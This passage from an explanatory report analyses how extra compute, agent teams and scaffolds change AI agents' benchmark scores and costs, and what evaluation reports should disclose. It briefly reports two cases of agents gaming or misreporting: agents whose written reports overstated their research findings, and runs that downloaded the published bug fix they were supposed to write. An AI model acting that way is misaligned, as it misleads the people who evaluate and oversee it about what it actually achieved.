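Giving each agent more time helped little on the network task, the only one where Wang and colleagues examined it. The average score was 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after 12. For the same cost as one 12-hour agent, a team of two working for six hours averaged 57.4. But the better of two independent six-hour agents averaged 57.6, so the gain came from the second attempt rather than cooperation. The six-hour scores come from the middle of 12-hour runs, and agents with an earlier deadline might have paced themselves differently. Stopping halfway could be much worse on a task that can't succeed until the last step, such as a long proof.

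A stronger model raises the average score, but it may leave less to gain from repetition. Wang and colleagues compared Qwen teams with single agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three GPT-5.6 models. They priced each Qwen agent's 12 hours of GPU time at about $18, so a team of ten cost about as much as one or two Sol agents. For the price of five Sol agents, the Qwen teams scored higher on four of eight tasks. On the Lean task, for example, eight teams scored 52.0 and five Sol agents 47.9, although one Sol agent beat one team.

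Sol's scores varied little between runs on most tasks, so buying more runs added little. The pricing method also matters. When costs were based on market token prices instead of GPU time, the best Qwen option matched or beat Sol on six of the eight tasks. But the comparison doesn't include teams of Sol agents, which an operator could also buy.

Teams may also help less when the model is stronger. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is stronger than Qwen3.8-27B, teams led on three of eight tasks, and on one of these their lead shrank from 11% with ten agents to 2% with 100. On the other five, they matched or trailed independent agents. When most attempts already score near the maximum, neither cooperation nor repeated attempts can raise the score much.

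### Where a lead agent should use workers

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (October 2026), Samway, D'souza and colleagues, mostly researchers at Cohere, asked which stage of a programming project benefits most from extra agents in a lead-and-worker team. They used the 200 tasks in ProgramBench. In each task, an agent gets a program that it can run but can't read, together with its documentation, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests score the result.

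In the table, the lead agent ran GPT-5.6 Sol and its workers ran either Sol or Luna, which costs $1.20 per million output tokens to Sol's $20. Except in the first row, the lead or solo agent had detailed instructions to plan, write and check the program. The lead could keep working while the workers ran.

| System | Score out of 100 | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol alone, brief instructions | 52.1 | $0.24 | 1.9 |
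| Sol alone, detailed instructions | 57.7 | $0.38 | 2.5 |
| Sol workers for planning | 63.6 | $1.24 | 5.1 |
| Sol workers for writing code | 59.3 | $0.84 | 4.2 |
| Sol workers for checking | 59.1 | $1.15 | 5.4 |
| Sol workers for all three stages | 63.2 | $2.55 | 7.6 |
| Luna workers for planning | 60.5 | $0.50 | 3.3 |
| Luna workers for writing code | 56.3 | $0.45 | 3.5 |

All-Sol teams generally scored higher than a solo agent but, according to Samway and colleagues, cost three to seven times as much. The cheapest improvement in the table was giving the solo agent detailed instructions, which raised its score by 5.6 points for $0.14 per task. A team of Sol planners added another 5.9 points for $0.86.

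Using workers only for planning scored the same as using them throughout, at about half the cost. In this benchmark, planning mostly means running the original program to find out what it does. Each planner ran it about seven times regardless of team size, so larger teams gathered more information. In tests with Luna workers, the total rose from 15 runs with two planners to 109 with sixteen.

Adding workers to write code did not help in the same way. Each worker's assignment became smaller, and the lead had to combine more pieces. But the lead's final check ran the original program only five or six times, whether the lead had combined two modules or sixteen. Scores stopped improving after four workers, both for writing code and for checking.

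Planning is also the stage where cheap workers are worth using. Luna planners achieved 47.5% of the gain from Sol planners for 13.9% of the added cost. When Luna workers wrote code, the team scored lower than Sol working alone and still cost more. A weak model can run a program and report the output correctly during planning, but when it writes the code, it leaves errors that the lead has to find.

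With sixteen Luna planners, the team came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team at 70% lower cost. Judging by the figures, that all-Sol team was the one that used workers in all three stages, at $2.55 per task. Compared with the team of Sol planners that cost $1.24 per task, the saving is closer to 40%, and the score is nearly two points lower. The result for sixteen planners comes from a single run of the benchmark, while the scores in the table are averages over three runs.

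The best stage to delegate depends on what the task leaves undecided. Samway and colleagues also used Commit0-Lite, in which agents fill in 16 Python libraries whose file layout, function outlines and tests already exist, so there is little left to discover. Delegating code writing was the best single-stage choice in eight of ten settings. This evidence is weak because there were only 16 tasks and one run per setting, and Sol already had perfect scores on 12 of the tasks.

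The choice of lead model matters too. A team of only Terra, the middle GPT-5.6 model, scored 54.5 at $1.08 per task when it delegated all three stages, whereas Sol alone scored 57.7 at $0.38. Claude Haiku 4.5 delegated readily, but its teams scored no higher than it did alone and cost about twice as much. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely delegated. Opus 4.8 gained 5.9 points at 2.3 times the cost, on a smaller set of 30 tasks.

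As in the experiments of Kim and colleagues, the teams had more compute than the agent they were compared with. For the price of the team of Sol planners, an operator could buy three solo attempts and compare their output with the original program's. Samway and colleagues did not test this, so their results are better evidence on how to spend money within a team than on whether to use a team.

### When a manager helps

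Wang and colleagues found that their teams did worse when a manager replaced the forum. The manager was one agent that assigned work to nine others and collected their reports. On the three tasks with reported results, managed teams did worse than both forum teams and independent agents at every budget. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average forum team scored 76.5.

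This does not directly contradict the ProgramBench results, because a managed team could plausibly beat one agent and still lose to ten. Wang and colleagues compared a managed team of ten with ten other agents, while Samway and colleagues compared a team with a single, cheaper agent.

The tasks also benefit from different kinds of cooperation. On the groundwater task, every agent can submit a complete answer and get a score within minutes. A better answer is useful to all its teammates, and going through a manager only delays sharing it. In ProgramBench, the workers gather different facts about one program, and someone has to turn them into a single piece of code. The lead therefore needs all the reports, while the workers have less use for each other's. Letting Sol agents send messages during the work did not change their scores by more than the noise.

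Managing also took less effort in the ProgramBench study. With planning workers, the lead made almost all its delegations in one burst and then wrote the program itself. In the other study, the manager had to keep nine agents busy for up to 12 hours, and workers sat idle whenever it responded slowly. That manager was also a much smaller model than Sol. No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

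### Other methods at equal compute

Operators who only need an answer to a question have simpler options. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg et al., 2026) compared 34 configurations of four methods to find the Pareto front, the set of configurations that no other configuration beats on accuracy without using more processing time. Processing time was estimated, and included the time needed to move the model's parameters out of memory.

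The main test used Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. A single answer was right 64.3% of the time. With up to about 20 times as much compute, the best majority vote reached 68.7%. Debate, in which agents revise their answers after reading each other's, reached 70.0%. The best method was a mixture of agents, at 71.4%. In this method, several copies of the model answer the question, the next layer of copies writes new answers based on all of those, and after a few layers one final copy combines them. A single agent that repeatedly revised its own answer did worse than one that stopped at its first answer.

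Debate uses more compute with each round because every agent keeps the earlier rounds in its context. In a mixture of agents, each layer reads only the answers from the layer before. The most efficient mixtures usually had one more copy per layer than layers, such as four copies in each of three layers.

Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about three points, so the gaps between the best methods are uncertain. Similar patterns did appear on a second benchmark and with a smaller model. Most of the gain was reached at five times the cost of a single answer. For budgets of three times that cost or less, Wunderlich and colleagues recommend the majority vote. At 15 to 20 times the cost, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 17.4% on the hardest questions but only from 94.4% to 96.6% on the easiest. An operator who can recognize easy questions could therefore save much of the money.

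Using a larger model worked better than using a small one heavily. No configuration of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 53%, even when it used more compute than a single answer from the 70-billion-parameter model. The Terra and Sol comparison on ProgramBench showed the same pattern, but the Qwen teams sometimes beat Sol. The Qwen teams had an automatic scorer that could pick out a rare good result, and exam questions have no such scorer.

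Cheap helper models also did badly here. Accuracy was 52.9% when the small model wrote the proposals and the large one combined them, and 69.6% when the roles were reversed. Luna planners could run a program and give Sol the resulting facts, but the small Llama model had to supply the reasoning, and the large model could not repair it when combining the proposals. These Llama models are from 2024 and do not reason at length before answering, so the size of the gains may differ for newer models.

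Combining models from several companies has so far added little over using the best one alone. In Wong, Zhang and colleagues' *Team of Thoughts* (2026), a lead model chose which other models to call. On the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, the team solved 77.9% in one attempt, and its best single member solved 76.5%. With five attempts each, the single model was slightly ahead, at 88.5% against 87.9%.

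### Rereading and waiting

The number of tokens an agent writes can be a poor guide to what it costs, because the model reads the whole record of the run at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 200,000 at the hundredth. The total is 10.1 million tokens, even though the final record is only 200,000 tokens long.

Providers charge less for text that the model has just processed, because they can store the intermediate results in a cache. Samway and colleagues list Sol's price as $4 per million new input tokens and $0.40 per million cached ones. In this example, reading would cost $40 without a cache and $4.76 with one that works perfectly, including $3.96 for rereading. With that cache, reading would cost $17.52 for a run of 200 steps, 3.7 times as much as for 100 steps, while two separate runs of 100 steps would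 cost $9.52.

Longer runs therefore need a way to shorten the record, and the method can affect both the result and the price. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a test from the ARC series in which the official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after each action and eventually removed older actions. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old material raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public tasks from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to a sixth.

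Splitting a job can also reduce rereading. Four workers taking 25 steps each would read 2.6 million tokens in total, while one agent taking 100 steps would read 10.1 million. This saving disappears if the workers do extra work. On ProgramBench, Sol made about 22 tool calls per task when working alone, while a team with planning workers made 85.

Extra work also explains why the teams did not finish sooner. The team of Sol planners took twice as long as the solo agent, and the team that delegated all three stages took three times as long. Making the lead wait for its workers raised the time for delegating all three stages from 7.6 to 9.5 minutes. But when leads had only brief instructions, those that did not have to wait scored about six points lower. They often acted on partial results or finished before the workers had reported.

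A large team needs a lot of hardware at once. To run 100 agents as one team on a GPU task, Wang and colleagues needed 40 GPUs for the model and another 100 for testing the agents' programs, all for 12 hours. Ten independent teams could run one after another on a tenth of that hardware, if the operator can wait five days for the result.

### Falling prices and human pay

The price of a given level of performance has been falling. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the share of this decline due to better algorithms. They looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and then adjusted for falling hardware prices. They also recommend that evaluators publish the cost of their tests and take it into account.

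On a log-linear curve, cheaper compute raises scores only modestly at a fixed budget. If a system gains ten points for each tenfold increase in compute, a fivefold fall in prices adds about seven points. Lower prices have a much larger effect on the cost of repeating an old result. If prices fell fivefold each year, a $10,000 run would cost $400 after two years. The first demonstration of an ability can therefore be a poor guide to when it becomes affordable.

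The philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern about time horizons in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Ord used a METR chart of the horizons that models reached under different spending limits. He divided each limit by the horizon to get an hourly cost, which he compared with $120 an hour for a software engineer.

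The models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour at their most economical point, but far more near their longest horizons. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks, and GPT-5 rose from $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, but cautioned that the chart covered few models and that its prices for OpenAI's models seemed to be rough estimates.

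Ord's method probably overstates the cost of a typical task. The spending limit has to be high enough for the longest tasks that contribute to the horizon, but he divides it by the horizon, which is shorter. In METR's records, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, although reaching a horizon in that range took a limit of more than $10. When more recent models succeed at tasks near their own 50% horizons, they cost roughly 3% of what a person would, and this share has not risen from model to model.

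Those figures leave out failed attempts and the work of telling them from successes, and models may succeed mainly on the cheap tasks. At Ord's human rate, 3% of the human cost of a one-hour task is $3.60. If half the attempts fail, the operator needs two on average, which cost $7.20. If a person spends ten minutes checking each attempt, that adds $40, so a reliable automatic check can be worth more than a cheaper model.

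The comparison has been less favorable to AI on open-ended research. The Decoder describes METR's "expenditure horizon", which measures agents' cost-effectiveness in dollars. Early results were underwhelming on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, though newer models could do better.

### When a larger budget does not buy an idea

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In that method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents did not know about the method and could run experiments to test their own ideas.

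The agents used thousands of dollars of GPU time. The best effort, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents' written reports also overstated what they had found. Two newer models did better but didn't fully match the human method. They had learned about it in training, so their results don't show that they could have invented it.

The agents could measure their progress, so a missing scorer does not explain the shortfall. Under the expected-best formula, more attempts help only if some are much better than average, and here none came close. The test covers a single invention, and a much larger budget or a different scaffold might have produced a better result. OpenAI's agents needed about 130 billion output tokens to find their Navier–Stokes proof, and a trial that stopped after a few thousand dollars might have given no sign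 that the proof was within reach.

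## What tests at a fixed budget and with one scaffold miss

Most evaluations cost far less than the Navier–Stokes run. Evaluators usually test a model with one scaffold and one limit on tokens, time or steps, then publish a single score. The same model might do much better with more compute or a different scaffold. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance, and the elicitation gap is how far a published score falls short of it.

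### How to measure a capability curve

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent five times on one task, with a cap of 10 million tokens per run, and notes how many tokens each run has used when it first gives a correct answer. Three runs succeed, after 1 million, 1.5 million and 6 million tokens, and two never do. The success rate is 0 below 1 million tokens, 20% from there, 40% from 1.5 million and 60% from 6 million. Averaging over many tasks turns these steps into a fairly smooth curve:

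S(t) = (1/N) Σ sᵢ·1(κᵢ ≤ t)

Here N is the number of runs, sᵢ is the final score of run i, and κᵢ is the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The last factor is 1 if κᵢ is within the budget t and 0 otherwise.

One set of long runs therefore also gives a score for every smaller budget. This assumes the agent would have worked the same way under a smaller limit, but an agent that knew it had only 1 million tokens might have submitted sooner.

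A cap of 1 million tokens would have given 20% in this example instead of 60%. A rule that allows only one submission can be just as restrictive. If the run that succeeded at 6 million tokens had first submitted a wrong answer at 2 million, it would have ended as a failure. The curve would then never rise above 40%, however high the cap, and this would look like a limit of the model.

A timeout has a less predictable effect, because the number of tokens an agent uses in an hour depends on how fast the provider runs the model and how long the agent's tools take to run. Two models with the same time limit can therefore have quite different token budgets.

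### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published such curves for 12 models and seven benchmarks. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in programming, math, medicine and expert knowledge. For the other two benchmarks, which covered cybersecurity, they reused earlier AISI runs, with ten models on one and five on the other.

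On the five main benchmarks, all models used the same simple scaffold. It summarized old text once the record passed 130,000 tokens and allowed up to 999 submissions per run. A run ended early if the model kept submitting equivalent answers. Each model made five runs per task with feedback on whether each submission was correct, and five with only confirmation that the software had saved its answer. The cybersecurity runs all had correctness feedback.

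The table gives the average gain from raising the usual budget to the study's cap, with the spread after the ±. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, assuming the gain grows linearly with the logarithm of the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced math) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
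| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line jobs) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The spreads for the two largest gains are almost as big as the gains themselves, so the benefit varied greatly between models. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks here, so each task is worth 8.3 points.

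The gains in points are hard to compare because the budget rose 625-fold on HealthBench and only 1.4-fold on TerminalBench. TerminalBench scores rose little mainly because the starting budget was already close to the cap. Per tenfold increase in budget, they rose almost as steeply as FrontierMath scores, and all six models were still improving at the cap. HealthBench scores were flat, with every model leveling off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

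AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a blog post about the same research, reports a larger gain of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro because it measures from 1 million to 10 million tokens, whereas the small gains in the table start at 7.3 million and 16 million. The 7.3 million figure corresponds to TerminalBench's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, but the median limit is 15 minutes. For most tasks, an ordinary TerminalBench run therefore stops much closer to 1 million tokens.

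The two results also fit numerically if the 25% is a relative increase, for example from 53% to 66%. On a straight line, going from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens would then add about 1.8 points, not far from the measured 1.3.

Extra compute can still help when the curve for one long run is flat. McFadyen and colleagues also divided the HealthBench cap among ten shorter runs, which produced at least one good answer on 78% of tasks, compared with 50% for a single run with the same total. On Humanity's Last Exam the share rose from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro it rose by less than three points. Newer models generally gained less from the split, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

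The HealthBench figure is probably too high because taking the best of ten runs favors those that the judge overrated, as in best-of-N. The judge was a model, and its scores differed from those of stronger judges by a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale of about 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel because they go in both directions, but that applies to an average, not to the best of ten runs.

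### What feedback adds

Allowing more than one submission raised scores on all five main benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it was not.

Without feedback, a model that has settled on a wrong answer has little reason to reconsider it. On this benchmark, 98% of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and the other 2% ran out of tokens. With feedback, the model can drop the wrong answer and try the next most plausible one. Reaching 90% of the gain took 13 submissions.

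Feedback made less difference on TerminalBench, where the agent can run its own programs and see many of its errors. Resubmission added 12.4 points with feedback and 8.4 without. On FrontierMath, it added 7.5 points with feedback and 5.3 without. The effect of feedback on eventual success was not statistically significant on either benchmark.

This setup resembles real use for some tasks but not others. A programmer often has tests, and a person trying to break into a computer can usually tell whether an attack has worked. Somebody with a new scientific question has no answer key, so the 25.2-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam is weak evidence of how useful the model would be to them.

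Even the scores without feedback can overstate how often a user, who normally gets one answer, would get a right one. A run counted as successful if any of its submissions was right, including one that the model later replaced. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks but did not change on SWE-Bench Pro. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. A small pilot suggested that a model judge could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks by choosing among the submissions.

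### What newer models gain from large budgets

A newer model's curve can be higher because the model solves new tasks, solves the same tasks more often, or needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues separated these effects on six benchmarks. They defined reach as the share of tasks a model solved in at least two runs. For those tasks, they defined reliability as the share of runs that succeeded and efficiency as the number of output tokens needed.

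Reach improved with newer models on all six benchmarks, reliability on five and efficiency on four. The estimated difference in reach between the oldest and newest models was 49 percentage points at average difficulty on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, but only 3.5 points on SWE-Bench Pro.

The efficiency results come from a regression on the base-10 logarithm of tokens. The coefficient for the cybersecurity tasks is −0.599, so the newest model needed about a quarter (10^−0.599) of the oldest model's tokens. On the 27 tasks that every model could solve, it needed about 40%. The 40% figure is a better guide to efficiency, because the first estimate uses a different set of tasks for each model.

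Harder tasks tend to need more tokens, so a low cap can hide much of the improvement a model could achieve with a larger budget. AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and estimates of a model's time horizon depend on where the cap is set.

### Late successes in cybersecurity

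AISI had already found a clear case of this in March 2026. With Irregular, an AI security company, it gave agents much larger token budgets than usual on private cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, and newer models gained more than older ones at higher budgets.

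A run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, testing one model five times on each of 71 tasks, the number in AISI's later study, would cost about $3,600. Few evaluators can afford to repeat this often for many models, but the cost is small compared with training a leading model.

Irregular proposes choosing budgets by cost per success, which is the cost of all the attempts divided by the number of successes. If the five runs in the opening example cost $1 per million tokens, a cap of 1 million tokens per run gives one success at a cost of $5. A cap of 1.5 million gives two successes at $3.50 each. A cap of 6 million gives three at $6.83 each, and raising it to 10 million increases the cost to $9.50 each because the two runs that fail continue for longer.

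AISI suggests that the lowest point on this curve can help evaluators measure capability without overspending. In the example, however, the budget at that point gives a success rate of 40%, and a larger one gives 60%. Cost per success helps show whether an attack or a job is worth paying for, but an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do has to keep raising the budget until the model stops solving new tasks. AISI is trying to define such "minimum informative budgets."

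### The same model in different scaffolds

McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment used a single scaffold, and another might have produced different curves. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the scaffold often matters more than the model on long tasks. It cites Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 45.9% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That is a gap of 9.5 points, while the six leading models differed by only 4.9 points in the standard scaffold.

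Their claim is limited to models of similar ability, which by definition differ little. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a broader comparison in which the scores of twelve models in one scaffold spanned 16.8 points, while those of one model in five scaffolds spanned 4.9.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a controlled comparison of three scaffolds and published predictions before collecting the data. The first scaffold simply alternated between reasoning and acting, the second wrote a plan and then carried it out, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. Starace tested five models on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts at each. GAIA questions are meant for a general assistant and can require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning.

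On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with the plain loop and 84% with the three roles. These scores exclude runs affected by a software error at the provider, which mostly occurred with the two structured scaffolds. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap from 28 points to 14. The true effect may lie in between if the error was more common on questions that needed many web requests.

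It is also unclear which part of the scaffold made the difference. The plain loop had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Those two had identical tools and helped Opus by similar amounts, so better tools could account for much of the gap. Starace ran all the models with reasoning mode off, which may have made a separate planning step more valuable than usual.

### Scaffold changes compared with reruns

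Starace measured each gap by subtracting the worst scaffold's score from the best one's. Chance alone would make this difference positive even for three identical scaffolds, so the gaps of four and six points for GPT-5.5 are weak evidence of a real effect.

Liu and Han tested seven models in three widely used coding scaffolds (Claude Code, OpenCode and the very simple mini-SWE-agent) on SWE-bench Verified, and reran the same setups for comparison. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning with the same scaffold. Changing the model altered 26%.

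Tests of four models on a larger set of 445 tasks gave 12 comparisons between two scaffolds. In eight of them, the data ruled out a difference of more than five points. The first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash showed a difference of at most 0.2 points between the scaffolds. When Liu and Han repeated the run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. The average difference over both runs was not statistically significant.

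There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode finished eight to nine points behind the other scaffolds, probably because it did not prompt the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit. This ended 34 runs, 33 of which failed. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

The scaffolds differed more in cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode for no detectable gain, although with Claude Opus 5.5 all three scaffolds cost nearly the same. Part of the difference comes from the instructions and tool descriptions that a scaffold sends at every step. These take 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, or 1.66 million and 80,000 tokens over 100 steps. The scaffold therefore affects how many steps an agent can take under a cap on total tokens. Even with its shorter instructions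 and tool descriptions, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where it took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104.

### How rankings reverse

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of scaffold can change how models compare, because a scaffold may not affect every model's score equally. The study tested four models in four scaffolds, with four attempts per task. The table shows the average success rates of two of the models on 45 software tasks.

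| Model | Codex CLI | OpenCode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 36.1% | 32.2% | 34.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 30.6% | 62.8% | 46.7% |
| Average | 33.3% | 47.5% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek leads by 5.5 points in Codex CLI, but MiniMax leads by 30.6 points in OpenCode. OpenCode's average is 7.1 points above the overall average. If OpenCode helped every model equally, DeepSeek would score about 41.3% with it (34.2 + 7.1), but it scores nine points lower. Statisticians call this difference an interaction because it comes from the combination of model and scaffold, not from either one alone.

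Interactions between models and scaffolds may explain why this study found larger effects than Liu and Han did. Across the four scaffolds, DeepSeek scored between 31% and 36% on these tasks, while Kimi K2.7 scored between 11% and 49%. A poor connection between a scaffold and a benchmark can also be mistaken for a scaffold effect. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

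Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also distinguish between failing a task and failing to finish properly. A run finishes properly if it ends normally and leaves something the evaluator can score. On a benchmark of office work lasting several simulated days, Kimi finished properly in every run with Codex CLI but scored only 12 out of 100. With another scaffold, DeepAgents, it finished properly in 53% of runs and scored 59. An agent can therefore finish every run properly and still do very poor work, and it can complete much of a task before crashing.

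Scaffolds can also affect measures of safe conduct. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how often four models followed banking rules in 156 cases. Qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first when a reviewer checked its work, with 93.6% of cases correct. It ranked last, with 82.1%, when it had to search for the bank's policy instead of having it in the prompt. The intervals for neighboring models overlap, so the exact ranks are uncertain, but Qwen did significantly worse with the search setup than with the reviewer.

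### Whether stronger models depend less on the scaffold

The scaffold can make a large difference for very small models. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) tested a model with about 2 billion parameters on tasks that each had to produce a working file. The model scored 0.821 out of 1 in the paper's own scaffold, also called Mingbird, and 0.271 in the best of three others. In those three, 53 of the model's 54 runs stopped within two minutes, although they had at least 90 minutes, so a larger budget would not have helped.

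The Mingbird scaffold checks the files before it lets an agent finish. Turning off five of its six checks of this kind lowered scores by 0.152 on new tasks. The developers were testing their own product, but comparing versions of the same scaffold is less open to bias than comparing it with competitors. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) also found that a larger model did not make up for a poor scaffold, at least between 0.75 and 4.7 billion parameters.

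The evidence on larger models is mixed. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 work tasks. Models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds. The rank correlation between average score and variation was −0.76, or −0.67 without the weakest model. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 39 points for the weakest model and between 5 and 9.5 points for each of the others.

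The share of tasks completed in full remained more sensitive, varying across scaffolds by 9.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, and by 13.5 points for GLM-5.3. Each combination of model and scaffold ran only once, so part of this variation is chance. If reruns changed 13% of outcomes, as they did on Liu and Han's hardest tasks, the best and worst of seven identical scaffolds would differ by about four points on 274 tasks, well below the measured differences.

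Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. With the runs affected by the provider's error excluded, the prediction held on the easier questions, where the gap fell from 25 points for Claude Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. In Liu and Han's study, by contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode.

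One possible explanation is that stronger models recover from more of a scaffold's faults, but can't work around a missing tool or a run that the scaffold ends too soon. If so, the average effect of the scaffold would shrink as models improve, but some pairings of a model and a scaffold would still perform badly. Harder tasks would bring back problems that had disappeared on easier ones. No study has yet followed the same scaffolds across several generations of models to test this.

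### What a report should state

Published evaluations often omit the information needed to interpret them. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including developers' reports and leaderboards, for the benchmarks in their study. Of these sources, 69% did not state a token budget, 77% did not state a time limit, and 46% did not state how many submissions the model could make. More than half did not give the number of runs per task.

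Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend testing all models either in one disclosed scaffold or in several. Using one scaffold is cheaper, but the resulting ranking applies only to that scaffold. In the software example above, which model came first would have depended on whether the test used Codex CLI or OpenCode. Using several scaffolds can show how the differences between models depend on the scaffold. *MedicalHarness* (2026) compared scaffolds in this way, holding the tasks, model version, context window and time limit fixed while each scaffold kept its own prompts, tool formats and stopping rules.

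The table shows what a usable report might contain for an invented evaluation.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, reasoning effort set to high |
| Scaffold | Name and version, list of tools, summary of old text after 130,000 tokens |
| Tuning | Two days of work on the prompts, using 20 separate tasks |
| Budget | 10 million tokens per run, counting everything read and written, with no time limit |
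| Submissions | Up to five, without feedback, and only the last one counts |
| Network access | None |
| Runs | Five on each of 100 tasks, with three crashes counted as failures |
| Result | 41% at 1 million tokens, 52% at 5 million, 55% at 10 million |
| Rerun | 54% at 10 million tokens, with 12% of outcomes changed |

Several of these items can change a score considerably. When Liu and Han first let agents use the internet, 71% of the runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix for the bug they were supposed to repair. Tuning matters because evaluators don't always spend the same effort on every model. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks adjusting scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and less on the rest. The six parts that Guo and colleagues distinguish can serve as a checklist for the scaffold.

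A report should also show whether the score was still rising at the budget cap. McFadyen and colleagues divide the gain over the last doubling of the budget by log₁₀(2), or 0.301, to get the gain per tenfold increase. The hypothetical system gained three points between 5 million and 10 million tokens, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. Its 55% score is therefore a lower bound on what it could achieve with more compute.

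They describe growth as weak when this rate is below 1 point. That corresponds to only 0.3 points over the last doubling, so the label depends heavily on chance. Two successes in that doubling are enough to exceed the threshold with 500 runs, and one is enough with the 60 runs that each model made on FrontierMath in each feedback condition.

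## How well performance at large budgets can be predicted

When a capability curve is still rising at the budget cap, evaluators can raise the cap, but few can afford to raise it a hundredfold, so they try to forecast the result from cheaper runs. They may forecast the performance of the same system with more compute, the same model in a better scaffold, or a model that doesn't exist yet.

Forecasting how the same system will perform at a larger budget requires the fewest assumptions. The model, scaffold and tasks stay fixed, so the forecast only assumes that the curve of performance against budget keeps its shape beyond the measured range. A forecast for a better scaffold assumes that future improvements in prompts, tools and memory will help about as much as past ones did. A forecast for a future model assumes that the trend across past models will continue, even if developers change how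 they train models. Forecasting how next year's agents will perform with a very large budget requires all three assumptions.

### Projecting coverage from a few attempts

The statistics are simplest for repeated sampling. The evaluator makes a few attempts at each task and counts the successes. A task with 3 successes in 10 attempts probably has a success rate around 30%. The evaluator uses the counts from all the tasks to estimate how success rates vary across the benchmark, and fits a formula to that distribution. Projected coverage after k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution, where p is a task's success rate on a single attempt.

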